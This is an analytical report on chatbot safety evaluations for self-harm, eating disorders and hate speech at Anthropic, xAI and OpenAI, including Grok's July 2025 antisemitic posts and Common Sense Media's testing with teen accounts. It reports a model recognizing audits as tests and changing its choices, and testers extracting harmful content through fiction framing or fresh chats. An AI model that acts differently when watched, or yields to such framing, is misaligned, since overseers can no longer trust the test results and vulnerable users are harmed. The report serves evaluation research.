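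| Makes unconditional promises about crisis-line confidentiality | More often | – | – | Did not do so |

The substitutes in the first row are activities meant to replace self-harm with a less dangerous sensation. Anthropic considers them undesirable because clinicians disagree about them and research has not shown that they reduce the urge to self-harm. Anthropic attributes Sonnet 5's lower single-turn score to such suggestions. The drop is statistically clear, but its importance depends partly on which clinicians are right, and a grader that accepted the suggestions might have found no drop.

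Expert review can also give a different impression from the score. Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, the multi-turn score without a system prompt rose from 44% to 58%, a difference that could be due to chance. The experts called the newer model's performance mixed. Opus 4.8 was better at acknowledging a despairing belief, such as that everyone would be better off without the user, without endorsing it. But it was slightly worse at recognizing coded references to suicide, and its answers were longer and less direct, which is a particular problem for someone in crisis.

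A serious weakness of these reviews is that Anthropic reports most findings in phrases such as "more often" and "slightly less reliable" without counts, so readers can't tell whether a behavior appeared in 2 of 50 conversations or in 20. Expert judgments also vary, as OpenAI found with its clinicians. Anthropic could address both problems by having two experts independently mark each listed behavior in every transcript, then publishing the counts and the rate of agreement.

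### Disordered eating

Anthropic reports single-turn scores for disordered eating but no multi-turn score. In September 2026, it still relied on its experts' qualitative review to judge longer conversations on the subject.

On single messages without a system prompt, Sonnet 5 gave harmless answers to 97.10% of risky requests, almost the same as Sonnet 4.6's 97.21%. On claude.ai, the rates were 99.55% for Sonnet 5 and 98.63% for Sonnet 4.6. In longer conversations, the experts saw Sonnet 5 make fewer statements that might make a user emotionally dependent on it. But after users disclosed disordered eating, they saw it give unnecessary personal figures, such as a user's body mass index or estimated calorie needs, slightly more often.

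Context makes these figures hard to grade. Anthropic found that when users described restricting their food, Fable 5.1 still tended to calculate such numbers, mostly to persuade them to eat more. This is well meant, but a person with an eating disorder may treat any number as a target. When users described binge eating or purging, Fable 5.1 gave numbers unprompted less often than Mythos 5 had. A single rate for "mentions calories" would combine these situations without showing why the model gave the numbers.

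Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 95.69% of risky single-turn requests (±0.96), compared with 97.88% (±0.66) for Mythos 5. Its failure rate was double that of Mythos 5 (4.3% versus 2.1%), and the gap between the scores is well outside the combined margin of about 1.2 points. Anthropic called the scores comparable and gave the difference less attention than it deserved. The system prompt raised Fable 5.1's score to 99.43% and removed most of the difference.

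Recognizing some failures requires facts that aren't in the conversation. The National Eating Disorders Association has discontinued its helpline, but Anthropic warned that Mythos 5 might still recommend it when used without a system prompt. On claude.ai, the system prompt instructs the model to recommend another organization's helpline. A grader that only checks whether an answer includes a helpline would pass an answer that recommends the discontinued one.

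### How reviewers' concerns changed the graders

Transcript review has also changed the quantitative tests. When reviewing Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic noted that the model sometimes delayed referring users to crisis services and occasionally used language that validated their reluctance to seek help. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company then split its multi-turn grader into two, one for suicide and one for self-harm, to better account for these concerns.

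Separating suicide from self-harm makes sense because the right response can differ. Someone planning suicide may need crisis support immediately, whereas someone who self-harms without wanting to die may need a different kind of help. A grader that applied the same rules to both could be too lenient about urgency in one case or too strict in the other.

Anthropic also moved prompts about disordered eating from the single-turn suicide and self-harm set into a separate test. Models do slightly worse on disordered eating, so removing those prompts should raise the self-harm score even if the model hasn't changed. The effect is probably small. Sonnet 4.6 scored 99.48% on self-harm and 98.07% on disordered eating, so it would score 99.34% on a combined set in which one prompt in ten was about disordered eating.

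It is not clear how much the new graders influenced later models. Sonnet 5's clearest improvement was offering crisis resources sooner, which addressed one of the problems experts had found in Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not say whether it had trained Sonnet 5 to fix this problem. But experts again found models validating users' reluctance to seek help, this time in Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.1.

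### Three scores for Mythos Preview

The scores for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to partners but not on claude.ai, show how much revising a test can change the result. The table below gives the multi-turn self-harm scores that Anthropic published at different times for three models. The last two columns are for models without a system prompt.

| Model | Mythos Preview card | Opus 4.8 card | Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 cards |
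|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 94% (±7) | 54% (±14) | 70% (±13) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 76% (±12) | 70% (±13) | 74% (±9) |
| Opus 4.8 | Not tested | 58% (±14) | 61% (±10) |

Mythos Preview's score fell by 40 points between its own system card and the one for Opus 4.8. If each score comes from 50 conversations, the model passed 47 the first time and 27 the second, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Anthropic attributed changes in earlier models' scores to "routine evaluation updates" without being more specific.

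Part of the variation could come from whether Mythos Preview used thinking. In the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic averaged its results with and without thinking to get 54%, while the 70% in the Sonnet 5 card is only with thinking. If nothing else had changed between those two cards, the score without thinking would have been 38%. But none of these scores is close to the 94% in Mythos Preview's own card, so the test itself must have changed.

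The split into two graders doesn't explain the fall either, because Anthropic had already made that change when it reported 94%. Anthropic may have changed the graders again, or the scenarios. The revision lowered Mythos Preview's score much more than Sonnet 4.6's, which fell only 6 points, perhaps because the revised test penalized faults that were common in Mythos Preview. Experts later noted that Mythos Preview had sometimes agreed too readily with hopeless statements and had validated self-harm as an effective way of coping.

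The revision also reversed the models' ranking. Mythos Preview scored 18 points above Sonnet 4.6 in its own card and 16 points below it in the next. As with OpenAI's tests, comparing models within one card is more reliable than comparing scores across cards, but even a ranking within one card can depend on which faults that card's rubric penalizes.

Anthropic was right to test older models again rather than reprint outdated scores. It could make the score changes easier to interpret by running the old and new graders on the same saved transcripts, so that any difference would come from the grader.

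### From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2

The Fable 5.1 card, published in September, gives the following scores for suicide and self-harm.

| Model | Single-turn, no system prompt | Single-turn, claude.ai | Multi-turn, no system prompt | Multi-turn, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 98.80% | 99.82% | 63% (±10) | 90% (±6) |
| Opus 5 | 99.28% | 100% | 69% (±9) | 90% (±9) |
| Fable 5 | 99.34% | 99.91% | 58% (±14) | 100% |
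| Fable 5.1 | 99.30% | 100% | 60% (±14) | 94% (±7) |

Scores on the single-turn test are close to the maximum on claude.ai, and the multi-turn differences without a system prompt are too small to rank the models. Fable 5's perfect multi-turn score is limited evidence, because Anthropic had reported 96% in June and, by the 3/n rule, a perfect score on 50 conversations is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

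The experts found several improvements in Fable 5.1 over Mythos 5. Fable 5.1 more often asked users directly whether they were having suicidal thoughts and distinguished those thoughts from an urge to self-harm without wanting to die. Its main weakness was that it tended to implicitly validate self-harm by acknowledging that it can bring relief. It also sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help and mildly amplified their bad experiences with crisis services.

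These statements always appeared in answers that discouraged self-harm and directed the user to human support. A grader that judged the overall message could easily pass these answers, but Anthropic considers the statements undesirable in any context. Before launch, it added an instruction to the claude.ai system prompt not to describe self-harm as effective, even if the user does, but this only partly solved the problem. When it released Fable 5, Anthropic had already found that prompting changed this behavior less than it changed others, and had suggested addressing it in training.

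The Opus models released around the same time did not clearly depart from this pattern. Anthropic found that Opus 5 behaved similarly to Opus 4.8 in multi-turn conversations across the safety tests, but that Opus 5's answers were longer and more detailed than desirable in some conversations about reducing harm. Later in September, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5's mental health results were comparable to Opus 5's.

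Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Its system card shows that the model often recognizes tests, which raises a further question about simulated conversations. Anthropic's automated audits look for misaligned behavior rather than self-harm advice, and they examine the model's internal activity as well as its answers. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model, a judge found evidence that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

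That doesn't establish that the model gives safer answers when it recognizes a test. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company offered little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changes the model's behavior. For self-harm, Anthropic could investigate this by matching simulated conversations with real ones on the same subject and having experts grade the model's replies to both. If the model did markedly better with simulated users, tests that use them would overstate how well it treats real people in distress.

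## Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 and the measurement of hate speech

Anthropic's system prompt raised Claude's self-harm scores, but instructions can also make a model worse. In July 2025, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic replies on the social network X for most of a day. xAI blamed a few lines of instructions. (The company is now part of SpaceX and also uses the name SpaceXAI.)

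X users can tag the account @grok in a thread, and the chatbot answers publicly. Everyone who reads the thread, including the people the chatbot insults, can see its mistakes.

### What Grok posted

On July 8, Grok accused a woman in a screenshot of celebrating the deaths of children in recent Texas floods. CBS News reported that Grok added a remark about her surname and, when users asked what it meant, linked Jewish surnames to extreme political activism. Another user asked which historical figure was best suited to deal with the problem, and Grok named Adolf Hitler. CNN's *X's AI chatbot Grok is making antisemitic posts* (2025) also described antisemitic tropes in unrelated Grok replies.

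The accusation was probably false as well. According to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), what appeared to be the same video was on TikTok as early as 2021, and the X account that Grok tagged seemed unconnected to the woman pictured. A grader that reads only Grok's reply can't tell that the accusation is probably false.

That evening, xAI stopped Grok from replying. The company said it was deleting posts and had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X," as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

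### The instructions xAI blamed

xAI apologized a few days later and traced the posts to a software update at about 11 pm Pacific time on July 7. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update accidentally brought back old instructions and was live for 16 hours, which would be until about 3 pm the next day.

xAI identified three lines of Grok's instructions as responsible, and the programmer Willison (2025) reproduced them on a blog. They instructed Grok to speak bluntly without fear of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. xAI concluded that these lines sometimes made Grok ignore its core values to engage the user, and that they also made it reinforce views users had already expressed, including hate speech in the same thread.

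Two of the three lines look harmless. Matching a customer's tone is ordinary advice for a chatbot, but in a thread full of contempt for Jews it amounts to an instruction to be contemptuous. A reviewer who hadn't tested the instructions in such a thread could easily have approved them.

xAI removed the old code, reworked the system and published the new system prompt. But its explanation was not the only one. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed to a different instruction, which xAI had added over the July 4 weekend, telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Musk wrote on July 9 that Grok had been too compliant with users. On July 12, in a post quoted by Maginative (2025), he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level."

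Musk's second comment fits poorly with xAI's position that the cause was independent of the underlying model, but all of these factors could have contributed. A model that has learned antisemitic tropes may rarely use them until its instructions and the conversation both encourage it. xAI published the lines but did not show how much each one mattered, which it could have done by running the same model on the same threads, removing one line at a time, and publishing the rate of hateful replies.

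### Why a test of the model alone can miss this

Grok's reply depends on the model, its instructions and the thread. Two of these together can have a much larger effect than either one alone. The following rates of hateful replies are invented to illustrate this.

| | Ordinary thread | Hateful thread |
|---|---|---|
| Safe instructions | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Faulty instructions | 0.1% | 20% |

A developer who tested the faulty instructions on ordinary messages would find one failure in 1,000 replies, and the same is true of testing safe instructions in hateful threads. Only a test that combined the two would find that one reply in five was hateful. If 1% of real threads were hateful, the overall rate with the faulty instructions would be

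0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20% ≈ 0.3%

or about 300 hateful public replies in every 100,000.

The July failure also came from a change in code rather than a new model. Developers usually publish safety results when they release a model, but a test can catch this kind of failure only if they rerun it whenever they change the text that the model receives. Checking a random sample of live replies would also help. If 0.3% of replies are hateful, a sample of 1,000 has about a 95% chance of including at least one, although the grader still has to recognize it.

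Web search adds another source of text that the developer does not control. Soon after launching Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI found that when users asked the model for its surname, it searched the web and picked up a viral meme about Grok calling itself "MechaHitler." In an explanation quoted by Willison, xAI said it had adjusted the prompts in response. A test could have found this failure only if it included web search and ran after the meme appeared.

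### What xAI's model cards measure

xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, as Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reported at the time. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated August 20, about six weeks after the antisemitic posts. It does not mention them, and it has no figure for hate speech.

The card's main safety test consists of thousands of requests for help with crimes, in six languages. Another model grades whether Grok refuses. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) lists the 12 prohibited activities the test is based on, which include child sexual exploitation, violent crime, hacking and weapons, but not hate speech. xAI reused the test in its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

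SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) describe broader tests than the company used before. The general refusal test now covers "the major policy categories." Self-harm, child safety and weapons each have separate results, but hate speech does not.

| Model | Harmful requests answered | Self-harm failures | Political or "epistemic" bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (August 2025) | 0.00 | Not reported | 0.36 |
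| Grok 4 Fast (September 2025) | 0.00 | Not reported | 0.79 |
| Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | 0.07 | Not reported | – |
| Grok 4.20 (April 2026) | 0.00 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Grok 4.5 (2026) | 1.1% | 0.50% | 20.4% |
| Grok 4.6 (August 2026) | 0.93% | 0.84% | Not reported |

(The results for Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 are for the versions that reason before answering. The dash marks a figure not compared here. The bias scores for Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast are averages on a scale from 0 to 1, so they are not comparable with Grok 4.5's percentage.)

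Readers can't tell whether hate speech is one of the major policy categories in the newer refusal test. Even if it is, the average could hide a serious problem, as with OpenAI's merged test sets. If hate speech made up 5% of the prompts, the model could comply with 10% of the hate speech prompts and 0.45% of the rest, and its overall rate would still be 0.93%.

A refusal test is also poorly suited to measuring what happened in July 2025, because it checks whether the model declines a harmful request, and some of Grok's worst replies answered questions that did not ask for hate speech. One user asked about a historical figure, and Grok praised Hitler. To measure this, xAI would need to give Grok ordinary and leading questions inside real threads and grade its replies for hate speech the user didn't ask for.

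xAI's political bias test comes somewhat closer to measuring hate speech. For Grok 4, xAI asked pairs of questions, such as whether conservatives are more violent than liberals and the reverse, and a grader compared the tone of the two answers. A similar test could show that a model treats one religion more harshly than another. But it would measure only the difference in tone, so a model that was equally hateful to both groups would get a perfect score.

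xAI did not test Grok 4 only as a bare model. It reported results for its web app too, and found that putting the refusal policy in the system prompt greatly reduced harmful answers. This makes the published score more realistic for that product. It also means that part of the protection is in the instructions, which an update can remove. And a result for the web app does not cover the account that replies on X, which had its own instructions in July. The Grok 4.6 card is further from that account, because SpaceXAI had not yet added the model to X when it published the card.

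xAI later found evidence that bad instructions had become more dangerous. In an automated audit, a tool built scenarios that pressured the model to misbehave. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of cases, compared with 16% for Grok 4 and 20% for Grok 4.1. xAI attributed the increase to the model's improved ability to follow system prompts. The audit covered misuse in general, but the result matters for hate speech too, since a model that follows good instructions more faithfully may also follow bad ones.

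OpenAI publishes a separate hate score for its main models, although that score moved by 17 points when the test changed. Anthropic bases its 16 test areas on its acceptable use rules, which also prohibit hateful behavior. Several of its cards include BBQ, a public test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't provide enough information to answer. BBQ tests for bias, so a model could pass it and still write hateful jokes on request. The three companies' hate results can't be compared with one another, but OpenAI's do show whether a new model did worse than the last one on the same prompts.

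Outside tests suggest that the missing figure matters. Microsoft sells access to Grok 4.3 through its cloud service, Azure. Its catalog page for the model, *grok-4.3*, reports that Microsoft's own evaluations found Grok 4.3 less safe than other models it sells the same way. The page lists hate and unfairness among the risks, along with the glorification of self-harm. Microsoft requires customers to use a safety system prompt and a content filter, but warns that these will probably not remove all the risks.

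SpaceXAI's recent safety announcements have focused on dangers other than hate speech. The new safeguards it described when it launched Grok 4.7 in September 2026 concerned malicious biology and cybersecurity requests (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). Giving these priority is defensible because they could lead to far more deaths than a hateful post, but that does not explain why a company whose chatbot had publicly praised Hitler would not also report a hate score.

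### Why hate speech is hard to score

Adding a hate category would not be enough, because graders often can't identify hate from the words alone. The target matters, which is why OpenAI separates hate from harassment. A slur can be an attack when a stranger uses it but friendly between members of the group it once insulted. A news report may quote a hateful statement to expose it, and a satirist may exaggerate one to mock the people who believe it.

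Hate speech can also be coded so that outsiders miss it. Grok's remark about the surname contained no slur and did not mention Jews. To understand it, a reader had to know that the surname is often associated with Jewish families and recognize the phrase as one antisemites use about people with such names. Grok's later explanation made the meaning obvious, but a grader given only the original reply might have passed it.

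### HateCheck and ToxiGen

Researchers built two influential tests to find out where automatic graders go wrong. In 2021, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues published *HateCheck*, a set of 3,728 short English posts. They decided what to include by reviewing earlier research and interviewing 21 people who worked on online hate at nonprofits.

The result was 29 types of test. Eighteen cover forms of hate, such as threats, dehumanizing statements and slurs with altered spelling. The other 11 cover acceptable posts that resemble hate, including reclaimed slurs, insults aimed at objects, and posts that quote hate in order to condemn it. Unlike a single accuracy figure, separate scores for each type show which kinds of post a grader misclassifies.

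Perspective API, the toxicity classifier that Gehman and colleagues had used, correctly classified about 90% of the hateful posts but only about 48% of the acceptable ones. It wrongly flagged more than four in five of the posts that quoted hate to condemn it. People who worked with targeted groups had raised this problem in the interviews, because it can silence users who argue against hate.

HateCheck can reveal a grader's weaknesses, but the HateCheck paper notes that passing the test does not prove a grader works well in general. Each test post also stands alone, so HateCheck could not have shown whether a grader would understand Grok's replies in a thread. The original version was only in English, but a multilingual version in 2022 added tests in ten more languages.

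*ToxiGen*, published by Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues in 2022, focuses on hate speech that contains no slurs or swearing. The researchers used GPT-3 to generate roughly 274,000 toxic and harmless statements about 13 minority groups. For part of the dataset, they ran a classifier alongside GPT-3 to steer it toward text the classifier would mislabel, which produced toxic statements classified as harmless and harmless statements classified as toxic.

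Human reviewers who checked a sample labeled 94.5% of its toxic examples as hate speech. Training existing classifiers on ToxiGen improved their results on human-written posts. Like OpenAI's template sentences, ToxiGen's harmless statements make a classifier less likely to treat a group's name as a sign of hate.

ToxiGen reflects what one language model could write in 2022, so it can't include codes that people have invented since. Its statements also lack the surrounding conversation that gives many coded remarks their meaning.

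### Whose judgment a label reflects

Both tests need people to decide what counts as hate, and their judgments often vary with their politics and beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked people about their politics and beliefs and had them rate how toxic posts were. In one part of the study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. More conservative raters, and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs, tended to rate anti-Black posts as less toxic. They were also more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic.

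Raters' nationality also affects how they label posts. For *CREHate* (2024), Lee, Jung and colleagues had people from Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States label 1,580 English posts. The majority labels from all five countries agreed on only 56% of the posts. The raters shared a language, so translation can't explain the disagreement.

Hiring more raters reduces the effect of random disagreement, but it doesn't correct for systematic differences between groups. Suppose 100 people rate a post, and 10 of them belong to the group it targets. Nine of those 10 call it hateful, as do 30 of the other 90. The total is 39%, so the majority label is "not hateful." Ten thousand raters in the same proportions would produce the same label with a smaller margin of error. If half of the raters came from the targeted group, about 62% would call the post hateful and the label would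 change.

In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Lam and colleagues made this choice explicit. Their system predicts how individual raters would label a post, and the developer chooses which kinds of people make up the "jury." With ordinary majority labels, the jury is in effect whoever happened to do the labeling. Moderators chose juries that were more diverse than the usual pool of raters, which changed 14% of the classifications.

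Members of a targeted group can also recognize acceptable uses of a word that a classifier misjudges. A 2024 study by Dorn, Kezar and colleagues examined LGBTQ slurs in posts that did not use them as insults. Gender-queer raters judged whether each post was harmful, given information about who had written it. The five language models tested did worst on posts apparently written by members of the group that the slur targets, and many of the posts the models flagged were of this kind. Their F1 scores on such posts were 0.24 or lower. F1 combines the share of harmful posts that a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

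### Coded hate, other languages and over-blocking since 2025

Newer graders still have these problems. In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's. All five missed too much coded hate, especially against LGBTQ people. They also flagged too many reclaimed slurs, replies that opposed hate, and harmless posts about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQ people. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better.

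These are opposite errors, so making a grader stricter or more lenient would reduce one but increase the other. They can also cancel out in a developer's results. If a grader misses 20 hateful answers and wrongly flags 20 harmless ones, the reported rate is correct even though 40 verdicts are wrong.

Changing the system that grades hate speech can change which groups are protected. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. The systems gave very different scores to identical sentences, and the differences were larger for some groups than for others. Some systems treated slurs as harmful almost regardless of context, while others gave more weight to the rest of the sentence. This makes companies especially hard to compare, since their hate scores may differ mainly because they use different grading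 systems.

Hate speech is even harder to detect in languages other than English. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a random sample of 240,000 posts from one day on Twitter in September 2022, covering eight languages and four countries where many people post in English. Detection models did much worse on this sample than on the datasets researchers normally use. They performed especially poorly in non-European languages and often confused offensive posts with hateful ones. The standard datasets contain far more hate than ordinary traffic, and that hate is often aimed at different targets, so success on them was a poor predictor of performance in real use.

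Regional knowledge is part of the solution. *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025) collected posts in 15 African languages and had native speakers who knew the local culture label them. It argues that platforms had often left such languages unmoderated or removed posts because of keywords taken out of context, partly because local communities had no role in labeling. Translating an English test would not fix this, because the test would still contain the targets and insults of English-speaking countries.

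xAI's refusal test does use translation. For Grok 4.6, SpaceXAI translated English prompts into Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. This is reasonable for a request to build a weapon, which means much the same in every language. For hate speech, it would test whether the model recognizes American or British prejudice in Arabic, but probably not whether it recognizes local sectarian insults.

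### One policy or many judgments

Developers have good reasons to use one written policy and one grader. They need to know whether a new model is worse than the last, which they can't tell when the standard changes with every group of raters. Users also deserve consistent rules. And not all raters' views should count equally when they disagree. If raters with racist beliefs find anti-Black posts less toxic, giving their views more weight would make the measurement worse.

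Detailed rules can also greatly reduce disagreement. In a 2022 paper on two ways of labeling subjective data, Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 posts. The group that relied on their own views had a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of about 0.2, while the group given detailed guidelines reached almost 0.8. Giving the third group a short definition of hate did not help, which suggests that a definition like OpenAI's needs many worked examples before graders will apply it consistently.

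Critics of the single label reply that such agreement shows only that raters applied the rules the same way. Somebody still had to decide whether a reclaimed slur is acceptable or whether a joke about a religion is criticism, and the score doesn't show who decided. A policy written mainly by English speakers in the United States can be consistent and still omit attacks that a reader in Nairobi or Jakarta would recognize.

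A developer could combine the two approaches by keeping one policy for comparing models, having people from the targeted groups and relevant regions label a sample of the same answers, and publishing how often their labels differ from the grader's. Where they differ consistently, the developer would have to change the policy or explain why it disagrees with the labelers. This would have been useful in Grok's case, since people familiar with antisemitic memes recognized the surname remark at once.

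Publishing results by target group would also require larger tests. OpenAI's definition of hate names eight characteristics, such as race and caste. If its August 2026 hate set had 57 prompts, as the scores suggest, and they were split evenly across the characteristics, each would have about seven. A model that passed all seven could still have a true failure rate of up to about 35% on hate based on that characteristic.

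## Human testers in 2026: GPT-Live and Common Sense Media

In 2026, people using the products themselves were still finding failures that typed prompts or single-conversation tests would miss, such as a poor response to a frightened voice or a problem that appears only when the user closes one conversation and starts another. OpenAI had red teamers test a new voice model, and an American nonprofit tested several chatbots through accounts that posed as teenagers.

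### GPT-Live: red teaming before safety training

GPT-Live-1, a voice model that OpenAI introduced in July 2026, can listen while it speaks. It tracks pauses and interruptions and continually decides whether to answer. This makes conversation more natural, but the model can also fail in new ways, such as talking over a person who is struggling to finish a sentence.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), internal and external red teamers first tested the model before it had any safety training, which gave the company a baseline. They completed two more rounds as OpenAI improved the safeguards. The testers worked in several languages and covered subjects including self-harm, emotional reliance, child-sounding voices, impersonation, scams and audio distortions.

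OpenAI used the early findings to prioritize fixes for sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. It also confirmed that the model already followed policy on voice cloning and impersonation. Ahmad and colleagues argue that human testing is particularly valuable early on, when developers have too little experience with a new system to know what a good benchmark would measure.

OpenAI reported that the later rounds confirmed its fixes were robust. It published no number of testers, no examples and no count of failures, so readers can't judge how hard the testers tried or what "robust" meant. (For GPT-4, it had at least listed the experts' fields and printed some of the model's answers.)

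The testers also worked without system-level protections. In the product, these protections can interrupt an unsafe answer, play a spoken safety message, show support resources or end the call. The tests therefore don't show how a person in crisis would react to a call that suddenly ends.

### Spoken prompts and real recordings

OpenAI also built two new quantitative tests to compare GPT-Live-1 with the model behind its earlier Advanced Voice Mode. One used difficult prompts that the company generated from its safety policies and converted to speech. The other used recordings that users had chosen to share. Both tests focused on the earlier voice models' weaknesses, so they may favor the new model. Neither estimates how often failures occur in ordinary use.

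| Category | Synthetic prompts, earlier model | Synthetic prompts, GPT-Live-1 | Real recordings, earlier model | Real recordings, GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Hate | 0.87 | 1.00 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Mental health | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.82 |

On self-harm, the share of unacceptable answers fell from 28% to 2% on the synthetic prompts and from 11% to 4% on the recordings. On emotional reliance, GPT-Live-1 gained 19 points on the synthetic prompts but lost 6 on the recordings, a loss OpenAI described as not statistically significant. A 6-point loss would be significant on 500 recordings, so OpenAI probably used fewer.

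OpenAI's explanation is that the synthetic prompts present clear risks, including rare ones, whereas real users are often more ambiguous, talk for longer and may keep trying to steer the model toward unsafe answers. The resulting failures can be subtler and less severe. A developer with only the synthetic test would have concluded that the model had become much better at handling emotional reliance. Emotional reliance was also one of the red team's priorities, and the recordings give little support to OpenAI's claim that its fixes were robust.

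The perfect score for hate comes only from synthetic prompts, and OpenAI did not list hate speech among the red team's subjects. OpenAI generated the prompts from its own policies and guidance, so the prompts could easily omit coded insults that the policy writers don't know.

It is also unclear how much these tests measured beyond the words spoken. For the real recordings, OpenAI transcribed the audio before generating an answer, so any distress in a user's voice may not have reached the model. The company did not say whether its graders listened to the model's spoken answers or, as with GPT-4o, read transcripts.

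Red teaming can supply better material for such tests. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the red-teaming data for GPT-4o included many voices and accents, which helped OpenAI check the model's refusals with different speakers.

### Common Sense Media's tests of Claude

Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families, tested Claude in January and February 2026 for its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026). Anthropic restricts Claude to adults, so the testers entered false ages to create accounts representing users aged 13 to 17. They used the website and the mobile app, with free and paid accounts, and switched web search and memory on and off. They also tested Health mode, a trial feature that can draw on a user's medical and fitness data.

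The testers told Claude about self-harm, suicidal thoughts or symptoms of psychosis, then pushed back against its advice or tried to change the subject. They avoided sophisticated jailbreaks that a typical teenager would be unlikely to attempt.

Within a single conversation, Claude did well. It offered crisis resources, including a panel for calling or texting 988, the US crisis line. When testers resisted, it kept directing them toward help. When one tester said they couldn't enjoy anything, Claude connected this to earlier signs of distress. It asked directly whether the tester had thoughts of self-harm and whether they had talked to a parent or doctor.

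Much of this protection disappeared when testers opened a new chat. Someone who had disclosed suicidal thoughts in one chat could receive dangerous information in the next that Claude had just refused to give. Claude's memory feature did not reliably prevent this, even when it was on. (OpenAI introduced its safety summaries for the same problem two months later.)

Claude also wrote some harmful material when testers presented a request as fiction. In many other cases, it warned against dangerous behavior and then gave details that undermined the warning. In one conversation about self-harm, it gave practical advice before asking the reason for the question. Anthropic's policy staff later saw a similar pattern in transcripts from Fable 5.1, a newer model, which makes it less likely that the nonprofit's testers had found an oddity.

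Common Sense Media reported that the main failures were reproducible and appeared consistently across testers. But it did not publish failure rates or the number of testers or conversations, so readers can't tell how common the failures were. If a failure occurred in three out of three attempts, for example, the true failure rate could plausibly be as low as 37%.

### Reports on other chatbots

Common Sense Media rated Claude a moderate risk overall, better than several competitors. In August 2025, it strongly recommended that nobody under 18 use Meta AI (Common Sense Media, 2025). It called the chatbot's self-harm detection "fundamentally broken" because the detection failed even when testers with teen accounts said explicitly that they were harming themselves. The nonprofit's Youth AI Safety Institute also lists Grok as an unacceptable risk.

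These ratings depend on which product and use the testers assessed. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) for mental health support rated a group of chatbots, including Claude, unacceptable. The moderate rating four months later was for Claude as a general assistant, and that report still advised teenagers not to use it for emotional support.

For the mental health report, Common Sense Media (2025) worked with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. All four had improved at handling explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm but consistently failed to recognize other mental health conditions. Harrison Dupré's *Report Finds That Leading Chatbots Are a Disaster for Teens* quoted the researchers' finding that performance "degraded dramatically" in longer conversations. OpenAI had acknowledged the same weakness in its own safeguards three months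 earlier.

Meta and OpenAI replied that the tests did not reflect their newer safeguards (Education Week, 2025). This is a fair objection to treating the findings as current, but it doesn't show that the new safeguards work.

Some later changes concerned tone. In *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026), Meta described using clinicians' feedback to make its chatbot acknowledge a teenager's feelings and avoid ending the conversation too abruptly.

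### Counting by hand: ChatGPT for Teens

Human testing can also produce rates if the testers use enough prompts and agree in advance on what to count. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) drew on more than 3,100 exchanges with five therapy apps. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) used the same prompts before and after a product launch.

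ChatGPT for Teens is a collection of settings and features that OpenAI launched in August 2026 for users aged 13 to 17. The testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them before the launch. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, so the reviewers could not adjust their standard to suit the answers.

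| Response to the 201 prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Offered a hotline or medical resource of any kind | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

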